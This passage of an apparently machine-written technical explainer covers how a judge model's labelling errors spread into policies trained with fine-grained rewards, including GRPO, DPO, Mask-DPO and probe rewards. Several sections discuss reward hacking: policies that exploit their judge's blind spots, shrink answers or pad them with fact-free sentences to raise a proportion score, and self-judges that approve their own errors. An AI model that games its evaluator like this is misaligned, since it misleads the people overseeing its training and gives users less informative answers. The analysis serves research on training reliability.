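# How a judge model's errors carry over into a policy trained on its fine-grained labels

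## How a judge's labels on parts of a response become training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a large body of text. Later stages of training adjust it using feedback on its own answers. That feedback used to come mostly from people, who are slow and expensive. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) put the cost of marking errors in a thousand short machine-written reports at about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. A growing share of the feedback now comes from other models, and training treats their judgments as correct.

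The policy is the model being trained. Reinforcement learning uses the term for whatever chooses the next action, which for a language model is the next token. The judge is the model that evaluates responses. It can be an ordinary language model with a prompt, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Some judges rate a response as a whole, while others label individual segments of it, such as sentences or steps in a calculation. Fine-grained preference training uses these segment labels to make the policy more or less likely to produce particular segments.

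A policy trained on a judge's labels may adopt the judge's mistakes, average them out or learn to exploit them, and sometimes it ends up better than the judge. The outcome depends largely on the kind of mistake and on how the training method turns a label into a change in the policy's probabilities.

Suppose a policy writes a three-sentence biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. It writes that she was born in London in 1815, published notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, and died in Paris in 1852. The third sentence is false because she died in London. A perfect judge would pass the first two sentences and fail the third.

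### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge makes a false acceptance if it passes the Paris sentence, and a false rejection if it fails the sentence about the notes, which is true. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad segments that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good segments that it fails. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, a measure of how informative the verdicts are. If a judge correctly applies a bad criterion, the fault is in the criterion rather than the verdict.

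The literature also calls these errors false positives and false negatives, but the two terms can swap meanings between fields. Papers on verifiers, the programs or models that check answers in mathematics and code, treat a correct answer as the positive class, so accepting a wrong answer is a false positive. In papers on hallucination detection, the goal is usually to find errors, so the positive class is the flagged sentence and a missed error is a false negative.

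| What the judge does | Name | In papers on verifiers | In most papers on hallucination detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a bad segment | False acceptance | False positive | False negative |
| Fails a good segment | False rejection | False negative | False positive |

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trains hallucination detectors on verdicts from GPT-5-mini and compares those verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It reports a false negative rate of 0.46 percent for the judge, which means that the judge almost never passes a wrong answer. A reader used to verifiers could easily take the figure to mean that the judge almost never fails a correct answer, but it fails 8.5 percent of them, typically because they are hedged or incompletely phrased. Those labels apply to whole answers, but a judge with the same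 tendency would presumably push a policy away from hedging if it labelled sentences.

### Rewards on segments

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response and receives a numerical reward. Training then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers that of tokens that led to less. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage, and each token's contribution to the update is proportional to its advantage.

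The expectation has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. If response *i* earns reward $r_i$, every token in it gets the advantage

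$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. The algorithm also clips each update, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, and it charges a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither safeguard depends on whether the labels are right.

Suppose the policy writes four biographies, two accurate and two containing an error, and each earns 1 if the judge passes every sentence and 0 otherwise. With correct verdicts, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the flawed biographies, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Training now reinforces that flawed biography. The advantages of the three correctly judged biographies also change, because the average reward has changed.

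If all four biographies are flawed and the judge fails them all, they score the same and the policy learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response, so it would drop this group. But if the judge wrongly passes one of the four, that biography gets +1.73, a stronger push than the good biographies got when every verdict was right. False acceptances therefore matter most on hard questions, where good responses are scarce.

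Labels on segments can enter this scheme in several ways, and the choice determines how far an error spreads. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for reasoning steps that normalises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. Suppose the four biographies have twelve sentences in total, six of which pass. The normalised scores for the Lovelace biography's three sentences are +1, +1 and −1, so their tokens get advantages of +1, 0 and −1 respectively. If the judge wrongly accepts the Paris claim in the third sentence, those advantages become roughly +2.5, +1.7 and +0.8. The error therefore also raises the advantage of the sentence about her birth, whose label was correct.

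Other methods apply each label only to the part of the response it describes. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a policy that adds, drops and links pieces of evidence, and gives each action's tokens a separate advantage. Training can then make a bad addition less likely while making a useful deletion later in the same response more likely. *SD-GRPO* (2026), a method for long texts about images, also computes a separate advantage for each segment, but its rewards come from comparison with known answers, not from a judge. When credit is local in this way, most of the direct harm from a wrong label is limited to the segment it was assigned to.

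At the other extreme, the checks on single claims are combined into one number. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two such rewards, one that gives the share of claims that check out and one that penalises a response for any factual inconsistency. The second penalises many correct long answers if the judge tends to reject true claims. If a judge wrongly fails 5 percent of true sentences, independently of one another, a fully correct twenty-sentence answer passes only 36 percent of the time. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) falls in between. It adds up the labels on all claims, subtracts a small penalty for each claim, and applies the total only to the claims' tokens, excluding those that state the policy's confidence, so one wrong label still changes the reward for every claim in the response.

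### Preference pairs

The second route does without explicit rewards. Training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and the policy learns to favour the better one. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from a quantity $h$ that any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has:

$$h(y) = \beta \left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

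Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a departure from the reference counts. So $h$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, and it works as an implicit reward. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, DPO minimises the loss

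$$L = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's implicit reward pulls ahead.

DPO weights each pair according to how the policy already ranks its two responses. At the start, the two implicit rewards are equal and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose correctly labelled pairs have since trained the policy to favour true biographies by an implicit reward margin of 2. A new pair with a correct label now has a weight of 0.12, while one the judge labelled backwards has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. DPO therefore gives the most weight to labels that contradict what the policy has learned, and some of those are the judge's mistakes.

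Segment labels can produce pairs by selection. The policy writes several biographies, the judge counts the sentences that pass, and the highest and lowest scorers become a pair. A false acceptance can lift the Paris biography to the winning side, and DPO then favours everything in it, Paris included. (Masking, which leaves selected sentences out of the loss, is one answer to this.)

A preference pair can also come from an edit. A person or model rewrites the failed sentence to say that Lovelace died in London, and the corrected biography is preferred over the original. The text before the edit is identical in both versions and cancels out of the loss, so the policy learns from the correction. The judge's errors have different effects with this method. After a false acceptance, such as the judge failing to flag Paris, nobody edits the sentence and no pair teaches the policy about the error.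 A false rejection does harm if the rewrite turns a true sentence into a false one, because the pair then rewards the false sentence.

In early work with edits, people supplied the labels. For *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in a model's descriptions of images, an average of 2.65 segments per response. Plain DPO counts every token equally, so *RLHF-V* gave the corrected segments extra weight. Training on 1,400 examples cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8 percent. Extra weight makes sense when careful people make the corrections, but it would amplify a model judge's errors too.

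CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, went further by building a chain of edits. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in 277 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model rewrote those passages one at a time, and each version formed a pair with the next. Human raters' judgments gave the resulting policy an Elo score (the rating system used in chess) of 1634, against 1465 for a policy trained on ordinary comparisons of two responses. Pairing each original with its final rewrite did nearly as well, at 1612, so the advantage seems to come more from revision itself than from making the edits in small steps. Pairs this similar are also hard to train on. With plain DPO the policy sometimes degenerated catastrophically, so training of this kind can go badly even when the labels are good. CH-Wang and colleagues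 used a different loss for their best results.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

The early model for training on segment rewards is Fine-Grained RLHF (the letters stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their policy, a small model called T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions from passages of Wikipedia. Crowdworkers marked its errors in three categories, each with its own unit:

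- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, in parts of sentences;
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, in sentences;
- missing information, in the answer as a whole.

They trained three judges on these marks, one per category, using a text encoder that cannot write answers. The first two judges gave +1 or −1 on the last token of each segment, and the third scored the complete answer. They then used PPO to train the policy on these scores. A correct factuality judge would give the segments of the Lovelace biography +1, +1 and −1.

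The judges were often wrong. The factuality judge matched the human label on 77.8 percent of sentences, and the relevance judge on 69.6 percent of its segments. The completeness judge ordered 70.9 percent of pairs correctly. Two crowdworkers who labelled the same answers agreed 92, 83 and 85 percent of the time on the same three questions. Still, the judges trained on finer labels did clearly better than one trained on the usual preferences between whole answers, which picked the human favourite in only 57.2 percent of pairs, when guessing would get 50 percent.

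The policy still improved in a human evaluation of 200 test questions. Its answers had fewer factual errors than those of the starting policy and of a policy trained on whole-answer preferences. They were more complete than the starting policy's answers in 23 percent of comparisons and less complete in 11.5 percent, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, raters preferred its answers to the preference-trained policy's in 30.5 percent of comparisons and preferred the other policy's in 24.5 percent. The judge's automatic scores show the share of sentences free of factual error rising from 74.9 to 81.6 percent, but the modest margins in the human evaluation deserve more trust because the policy was trained against that same judge.

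A second experiment, on toxic language, comes close to isolating the effect of granularity. Both conditions used the same judge, a toxicity classifier called Perspective. One gave a single reward for the finished text, and the other rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity score. The average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Here too, the training judge did the final scoring, so the result shows that the policy learned Perspective's verdicts, including any errors, faster and more fully with sentence rewards.

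A judge that errs on more than one sentence in five can still make a policy more factual. It is harder to tell which of the judge's errors affected what the policy learned. Wu and colleagues examined twenty of the factuality judge's mistakes and found that many were on sentences that rephrased the source passage instead of copying it. When they removed the relevance judge, the policy copied so much from the passages that its answers grew by about three quarters. If the mistakes on rephrased sentences were mostly false rejections, copying would have been the safe way to earn reward. But the experiment did not rule out a simpler explanation, that the completeness judge still rewarded padding and nothing penalized it anymore.

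### How well language models label spans

Prompting a language model is a tempting alternative because it doesn't require the thousands of human annotations that those judges needed. Kasner and colleagues tested how closely six prompted models matched human annotators when marking errors in reports generated from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's marks that match human ones with the share of human marks that the model finds. On the reports, the best model, o3-mini, scored 0.33 when the type of error had to match and 0.46 when it didn't. On propaganda, which had eighteen categories, no model scored above 0.14 when the type had to match.

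Those figures look so poor partly because of the measure used. When the researchers inspected 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made each one, they judged 49.5 percent fully correct. The figure was 45.3 percent for a sample from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test.

Over-flagging is a more worrying problem in a judge. Professional translators marked nothing in 66 percent of the translations, compared with 50 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 7 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for Llama 3.3. If the models' marks were used as training labels, many of the extra ones would be false rejections.

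All six models are now old. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on six kinds of text and found an average F1 of 0.50 for the exact words at fault and 0.69 for the sentences containing them. Sentence scores are higher partly because they hide disagreements about where an error begins and ends. People disagree about this too, and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had negligible agreement on exact spans. This is a decent argument for using sentence labels in training.

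GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with about three quarters of the 10,066 spans that people had flagged. Huang and Lane had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, sort the 2,524 misses, and it attributed 64 percent to mistakes by the human labellers. That would leave about 900 real misses, mostly subtle ones such as overgeneralisations and unsupported details. One model's assessment of another is weak evidence, but Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with human adjudicators in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* The adjudicators reviewed news summaries on which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other and contradicted the original human label. They sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another, though reading the models' explanations first may have swayed them. Even so, a judge's disagreement with human labels is at best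 a rough estimate of its error rate.

An average also hides where the errors are. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a model judge with people on records of AI agents at work in industrial settings. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.595 for errors visible in one place and at most 0.211 for errors that show up only when a reader connects several steps. The labels covered whole records, but a judge that sees one sentence at a time would hardly do better on errors that span several steps. Classifiers trained to find hallucinations have a different weakness because they reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. Huang and Lane found that a detector called PsiloQA, 96 percent of whose training examples contained hallucinations, flagged far too much on texts where hallucinations are rare. Another detector, trained on mostly clean summaries,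 flagged too little on other texts.

Asking the same judge twice helps little. For long factual answers, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* had GPT-5-mini recheck responses it had marked as wrong, with no reference text in either pass. The recheck threw out only 1.4 to 6.6 percent of responses. The paper attributes this to both passes drawing on the same internal knowledge, so a gap in that knowledge produces the same wrong label each time.

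### What "better than its judge" can mean

A claim that a policy has outgrown its judge can have three different meanings, and we specify which one each later case tests.

We can test whether the policy solves the task more often than the judge would by having both write the Lovelace biography and counting the errors in each. This test doesn't apply to Wu and colleagues' judges, which cannot generate text.

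To test whether the policy tells good from bad better than the judge does, we can compare how each ranks the Paris and London versions. A policy trained with DPO doesn't have to be prompted for a ranking, because its implicit reward already provides one.

We can compare the trained policy with a hypothetical one that copies the judge's verdicts exactly, and so would write "Paris" wherever the judge accepts that answer, even when it is wrong. If the trained policy does better than the hypothetical one, it has filtered out some of the judge's errors during training.

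A policy can write better than its judge without correcting any of the judge's labeling errors. For example, a judge might write a correct biography 40 percent of the time but spot a false sentence 95 percent of the time. A policy that follows this judge's labels exactly might well write a correct biography 60 percent of the time.

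## Sentence labels from a hallucination annotator in Mask-DPO

Masking can stop DPO from favouring a false sentence, such as the one about Lovelace's death in Paris, just because it is in the preferred response. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's sentence labels twice, first to choose which responses to compare and then to choose which sentences to mask.

### From sentence labels to a loss

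Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. The policy writes 32 responses to each question without seeing any documents. The judge, a model called ANAH-v2 that its developers describe as a hallucination annotator, does see a reference document and gives each sentence one of four labels:

- "no hallucination", if the document supports the sentence;
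- "contradictory", if the document conflicts with it;
- "unverifiable", if the document doesn't settle the matter;
- "no facts", if the sentence contains nothing to check.

Sentences with the first or last label count as correct, and sentences with the other two count as hallucinations. A response's score is the share of its sentences that are correct. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 32 responses become a preference pair, unless the preferred response has no correct sentences or the other has no incorrect ones.

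Ordinary DPO computes the implicit reward $h$ from every sentence in a response. Mask-DPO uses only the passed sentences of the preferred response $y_w$ and only the failed sentences of the dispreferred response $y_l$:

$$h_w = \beta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{passed}(y_w)} \log \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})} \qquad h_l = \beta \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failed}(y_l)} \log \frac{\pi(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

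Here $s_i$ is a sentence and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it in the response. The two sums replace $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ in the DPO loss, which is otherwise unchanged. The masked sentences stay in the text as context. If the annotator catches the error "Paris" in the preferred biography, training doesn't push the policy towards "Paris", but the policy still learns to write the next true sentence after a false one.

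### How good the annotator is

In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) built the annotator from InternLM2-7B, a small open model, and had it label much of its own training data. They trained the first annotator on about 12,000 sentences whose labels people had checked, used it to label more responses, and trained a new annotator on the enlarged set. After another round, the set had 822,520 sentences. The annotator judged each new sentence 32 times, and the most common label went into the data. Voting removes occasional errors, but a mistake the annotator makes most of the time survives the vote and becomes training data for the next annotator.

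Much of the annotator's advantage over the policy comes from the reference document. By ANAH-v2's count, InternLM2-7B hallucinated in 88 percent of sentences when it answered without a document and in 19 percent with one. So the annotator can label answers that its base model could not have written from memory.

On a test set from its own domain, ANAH-v2 was 89.55 percent accurate with 32 votes and 88.03 percent with a single judgment. The best annotator in its predecessor, *ANAH* (2024), reached 81.01 percent. On HaluEval, an outside collection of correct and hallucinated answers, ANAH-v2 was 81.54 percent accurate. The in-domain figure may be too high, because the test labels began as GPT-4's annotations and the people who revised them tended not to change them. But some of the measured errors are harmless here, because confusing "contradictory" with "unverifiable" lowers the accuracy without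 changing the mask.

The published results don't give separate rates for false acceptance and false rejection. The labelling rules suggest that some true statements will be rejected, because a statement counts as a hallucination if it is missing from the document. The annotator applies its criterion correctly in these cases, but for a policy being trained to be more factual, the label is equivalent to a false rejection.

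*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) studied this mismatch on 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. Labelling methods that required support in a reference erred mostly by flagging correct answers. Asking the judge about factual correctness instead brought its labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model. The references were short answers, and each label covered a whole response. ANAH-v2 works from a full document, so it should flag fewer true statements that are missing from its reference, but it will still flag some.

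### Where a wrong label ends up

The annotator can miss a false sentence or flag a true one, in either the preferred or the dispreferred responses, and only two of these four errors teach the policy something wrong. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses each contain 10,000 sentences, half of them false. The annotator misses 20 percent of the false sentences and flags 10 percent of the true ones.

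| Response | Annotator's error | Sentences affected | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Passes a false sentence | 1,000 | Reinforces a falsehood |
| Preferred | Flags a true sentence | 500 | Discards a good example |
| Dispreferred | Flags a true sentence | 500 | Suppresses a truth |
| Dispreferred | Passes a false sentence | 1,000 | Discards a bad example |

Training then reinforces 4,500 true sentences and 1,000 false ones, so 18 percent of the reinforced sentences are false. It suppresses 4,000 false sentences and 500 true ones, so 11 percent of the suppressed sentences are true. Unmasked DPO would reinforce all 10,000 preferred sentences, half of them false, and suppress all 10,000 others, half of them true.

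The annotator in this example is wrong on 15 percent of sentences, which lies between ANAH-v2's error rates on its own test set and on HaluEval. The share of false sentences in the reinforced set also depends on how many errors are missed falsehoods and how many are true sentences flagged as false, but that breakdown is missing. If half the sentences are false and all of ANAH-v2's in-domain errors are missed falsehoods, 17 percent of the reinforced set is false, but that share falls to zero if all the errors are true sentences flagged as false.

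Real pairs don't have equal shares of false sentences, because the method picks the best and worst of 32 responses. If a share $f$ of the preferred sentences is false, and the annotator has a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$, then the wrong share of the reinforced set is

$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

This is smaller than $f$ whenever $a + r$ is below 1, that is, whenever J is positive. If 20 percent of the preferred sentences and 80 percent of the dispreferred ones are false, the share of false sentences in the reinforced set falls from 20 to 5 percent, and the share of true sentences in the suppressed set falls from 20 to 3 percent. On a hard question, even the best of 32 responses may be 80 percent false, and then 47 percent of the reinforced sentences are false.

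Random errors do less harm than these percentages suggest. In the equal-shares example, training reinforces 1,000 false sentences but suppresses 4,000, so on balance it still discourages falsehoods. Patterned errors are not offset in this way. If the annotator always accepts invented book titles, training reinforces every invented title in a preferred response and suppresses none in the rejected ones. Selection adds to the problem, because a response full of undetected inventions gets a high score and is more likely to be preferred. Unmasked DPO would train on the invented titles in both responses, so their effects would partly cancel. Masking could therefore increase the kinds of errors the annotator misses while reducing the others. Gu and colleagues did not test for this.

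### Two evaluators, two sizes of improvement

Gu and colleagues evaluated the trained policy on 177 questions about topics that did not appear in training and on 183 requests for biographies. They used ANAH-v2 again for the questions and FactScore for both sets. FactScore is an older evaluator that splits a text into small factual claims and checks each against a knowledge source, usually Wikipedia.

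| Model | ANAH-v2, test questions | FactScore, same questions | FactScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 49.19% | 19.43% | 30.29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 53.44% | 21.92% | 40.47% |
| FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% | 37.97% |
| Unmasked DPO with ANAH-v2 | 68.44% | 23.43% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% | 39.39% |

The policy improved by 28 points when scored by the annotator that supplied its training labels, but the gain was 6 points when the same answers were scored with FactScore, and 9 points with FactScore on biographies.

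ANAH-v2 and FactScore use different scales, so the missing 22 points can't be treated as the policy's exploitation of ANAH-v2's mistakes. ANAH-v2 counts sentences, including those with no facts, and FactScore counts claims. The two evaluators also evidently differed in what they counted as supported, even before the policy was trained. A sentence should pass only if all its claims are right, so the share of correct sentences should be lower than the share of correct claims. But before training, 49 percent of sentences were scored as correct and only 19 percent of claims.

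The FactScore results show that the improvement isn't purely an artefact of the training annotator. Both evaluators rank the five models in the same order on the test questions. The mask improves the score under both, by 9 points with ANAH-v2 and 2 with FactScore. Gu and colleagues say that using one annotator for both training and evaluation creates a risk of reward hacking, which the second evaluator reduces but can't rule out.

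Mask-DPO also reports an experiment that sampled many answers per question and had ANAH-v2 pick the best. The untrained policy's best of 16 scored 73 percent, slightly more than a single answer from the trained policy, at 71 percent. Training thus achieved about as much as selection by the annotator, without the extra samples. With 256 samples the trained policy was still ahead, by 94 to 81 percent, which the paper takes as evidence that training changed the model's internal knowledge. But ANAH-v2 both picked and graded these answers, so any falsehood it misses improves an answer's chance of being picked and also raises its score.

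Because the test topics are new, a wrong label on a particular date or name in training can hardly reappear in the test. Whatever carries over must be more general, such as a habit of making certain kinds of statement. None of these experiments shows whether the policy filtered out any of ANAH-v2's errors. Testing that would require a set of sentences that people had confirmed the annotator labeled wrongly.

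### What happened to correct content

A policy can raise its share of correct claims by making fewer claims. On the test questions, correct claims per answer barely changed with training, from 5.95 to 5.90 as measured by FactScore, while incorrect claims fell from 21.29 to 18.59. On biographies, correct claims fell from 16.83 to 12.16 and incorrect ones from 31.57 to 15.24. FactTune kept 15.93 correct claims per biography, so Mask-DPO's lead of 1.4 points over it came with about a quarter fewer correct claims. A reader who wants an informative biography might well prefer FactTune's.

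True sentences wrongly flagged as false could have caused some of this loss, but a reward can encourage a policy to say less even when the labels are accurate. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward given only to answers with no unsupported sentences. The share of such answers rose from 21 to 41 percent, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and coverage of the information a good answer needed fell from 0.459 to 0.334. The reward penalized unsupported content but not missing content. Mask-DPO's score has a similar weakness because it is a proportion, so a response with three safe, true sentences scores higher than one with nine true sentences and one false one.

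A policy can also raise its score by writing sentences without facts, since these count as passes. Gu and colleagues print one answer from before and after training, about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant. The untrained policy mentions that the pendants are made of greenstone and that women traditionally wore them, both of which the reference document supports. The trained policy leaves out both facts, repeats that the object is sacred and important to Māori heritage, and ends by saying it hopes this helps. One example proves little, and the average answer shrank from 5.3 sentences to 4.0, which is evidence against heavy padding.

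### Does a better annotator make a better policy?

FactTune, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains with ordinary DPO on automatically scored responses. Gu and colleagues ran a version that used scores from FactScore, so comparing it with their own unmasked DPO, which used ANAH-v2's labels, is close to comparing two annotators. The policy trained on ANAH-v2's labels scored 68.44 percent to FactTune's 56.83 on ANAH-v2's scale, and 23.43 percent to 22.67 on FactScore's. Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotator clearly matters, and they point out that FactTune scored lower even on the scale used to train it.

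The comparison suggests that a better-matched annotator helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotator's accuracy. The gap between the two policies is large when scored with ANAH-v2, the winning policy's own annotator, but less than one point when scored with FactScore. ANAH-v2 was trained on data from the same domain as the test questions, while FactScore was designed for biographies. The annotators also count different units, so they would pick different pairs even if neither made a mistake. The FactTune policy also wrote more, with 7.45 correct claims per answer against 5.71 for the other policy.

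More accurate preferred responses can make the policy worse. In one variant, Gu and colleagues let the policy read the reference document while writing the preferred responses, but not the dispreferred ones. This should have made the preferred responses more accurate, yet the trained policy scored 39.43 percent, about ten points below its score before training. The number of incorrect sentences nearly tripled. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between the two prompts. Plausibly, the policy learned to state the kind of detail it could only have taken from a document, and then invented such details when it had no document.

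### A policy that checks its own claims

A policy can also judge its own answers, without an outside annotator. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), it does this with Wikipedia as the source of truth. The policy writes an answer, then splits it into sentences and those into single statements. For each statement, it receives retrieved passages, chooses one of five verdicts, from "correct" through "vague" to "wrong", and rates how informative the statement is. The rewards go to the last token of each statement or sentence, and PPO updates the policy, which then judges its next answers.

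Retrieval gives the policy information it lacked while writing, so it can catch an error it would otherwise repeat from memory. But the policy can also misread the retrieved passages in the same way it misunderstood the question. Wen and colleagues warn that a model might approve its own errors and so reinforce them.

Mask-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average FactScore over three test sets from 0.639 to 0.686, while FactTune with DPO reached only 0.645. The final scoring used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. However, the share of biography requests that Llama answered fell from 84 to 79 percent, and for a Qwen2.5-7B policy it fell from 73 to 59 percent.

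The reward values help explain why such a policy becomes cautious. For Llama, a statement judged correct received a reward of 0.2 and one judged wrong received −2.2, before scaling by informativeness. If the judge marks a share $r$ of true statements as wrong, a true statement receives $0.2(1-r) - 2.2r$ on average, which is negative once $r$ exceeds 8 percent. Above that rate, the truthfulness reward teaches the policy to avoid even true statements, and only a separate reward for informative content counteracts this. For Qwen, the values were 0.45 and −1.7, which put the threshold at 21 percent.

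Wen and colleagues also replaced the self-judging policy with fixed judges, and the effect on content was dramatic:

| Judge for the Llama policy | FactScore, biographies | Correct claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 17.65 |
| DeepSeekV2-Lite | 0.520 | 5.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 6.78 |
| Fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.575 | 15.06 |
| The policy itself | 0.558 | 17.30 |

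The policies trained with the Qwen judge and the fixed Llama judge had almost the same FactScore, but the first lost more than half of its correct claims and the second about 15 percent. The Qwen policy trained with the DeepSeek judge, under its gentler reward values, kept nearly all its correct claims. We would expect this if the DeepSeek judge's false rejection rate lay between the two tipping points, but nobody measured that rate, and the two policies differ in other ways.

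### Labels on claims and tokens

A sentence label is still coarse. If one date in a long sentence of a dispreferred response is wrong, Mask-DPO suppresses the whole sentence. Some recent work uses even coarser labels, which mark an entire response as factual or not. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) used such labels to reduce hallucinations in seven models, but acknowledges that the labels can't represent a partly correct answer.

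Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, went down to tokens. Their judge checks each claim against a document and then marks the few words responsible for an error. Those tokens get an advantage of −1. Tokens in supported claims share a positive advantage of the same total size, so the policy has no overall incentive to write more or less. On questions about finance, penalising the whole claim instead of the wrong words cut the Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.6. (The Q-Score multiplies the share of answers without hallucinations by a measure of how informative they are.)

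Li and colleagues then added random errors to the labels, in one of the few direct tests of wrong labels finer than the whole response. The Q-Score fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when 20 percent of the hallucinated tokens went unpenalized, and to 33.2 when 20 percent of the tokens in supported claims were wrongly penalized. The wrongful penalties also did more harm to both faithfulness and informativeness.

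The two conditions have equal error rates but unequal numbers of errors, because hallucinated tokens made up only 2.8 percent of a typical response. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has 28 hallucinated ones and 400 in supported claims. Missing a fifth of the hallucinated tokens produces about 6 wrong labels, while flagging a fifth of the supported ones produces 80, so most penalties would fall on true content. The experiment shows that when hallucinations are rare, even a modest false rejection rate can outweigh the useful signal. It doesn't show that a single false rejection does more harm than a single false acceptance. Mask-DPO has some protection against this problem because it ignores a wrongly flagged sentence in a preferred response, whereas BALTO penalises every flagged token.

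The judge's more common error seems to be the more harmful one, flagging claims that are not hallucinated. In a check against human labels on 90 answers, it found 92.4 percent of the hallucinated claims, but 18.7 percent of the claims it flagged were fine.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to give less weight to verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The system removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and asks the judge again. If the verdict barely changes, it probably didn't rest on the evidence, so the training signal for that claim stays closer to the ordinary reward for the whole response. In a pilot with three judges, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more often right. For a policy with 3 billion parameters, trusting every verdict equally lowered the average score on four hallucination tests from 25.36 to 24.43, a small loss about as large as that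 from spreading each claim's signal over its whole sentence.

The reliability test may also excuse some invented claims. If the policy invents a claim that the documents don't address, removing a sentence changes nothing, so the method discounts a correct verdict of "unsupported". It is equally lenient toward true claims that the documents omit, which ANAH-v2's "unverifiable" label punishes. Without another source of evidence, the judge can't distinguish these true claims from the invented ones.

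## Probes that label factual claims and grade corrections

A judge that can search the web has another source of evidence, but searching for every claim during training is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimate that 300 training steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge would cost at least $344,000. Instead, they had Gemini label a fixed set of examples, trained small probes to imitate its labels, and used the probes' scores as rewards. Computing those rewards cost about $3,800, not counting Gemini's labelling. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards, where a feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as whether a claim is true.

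The policy is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The probes take its activations as input, which are the numbers each layer computes for every token. The method relies on the activations containing information about a claim's truth that the model doesn't use when it writes.

### Four probes and a reward

Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 LongFact++ questions, which call for names, dates, citations and other checkable details. Gemini picked out about five million claims and checked each one twice. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Overall, 65 percent of claims were supported, 23 percent unsupported and the rest undecided.

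Gemma then had to respond to each unsupported claim by standing by it, retracting it or correcting it, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right thing. Four probes learned from all these labels:

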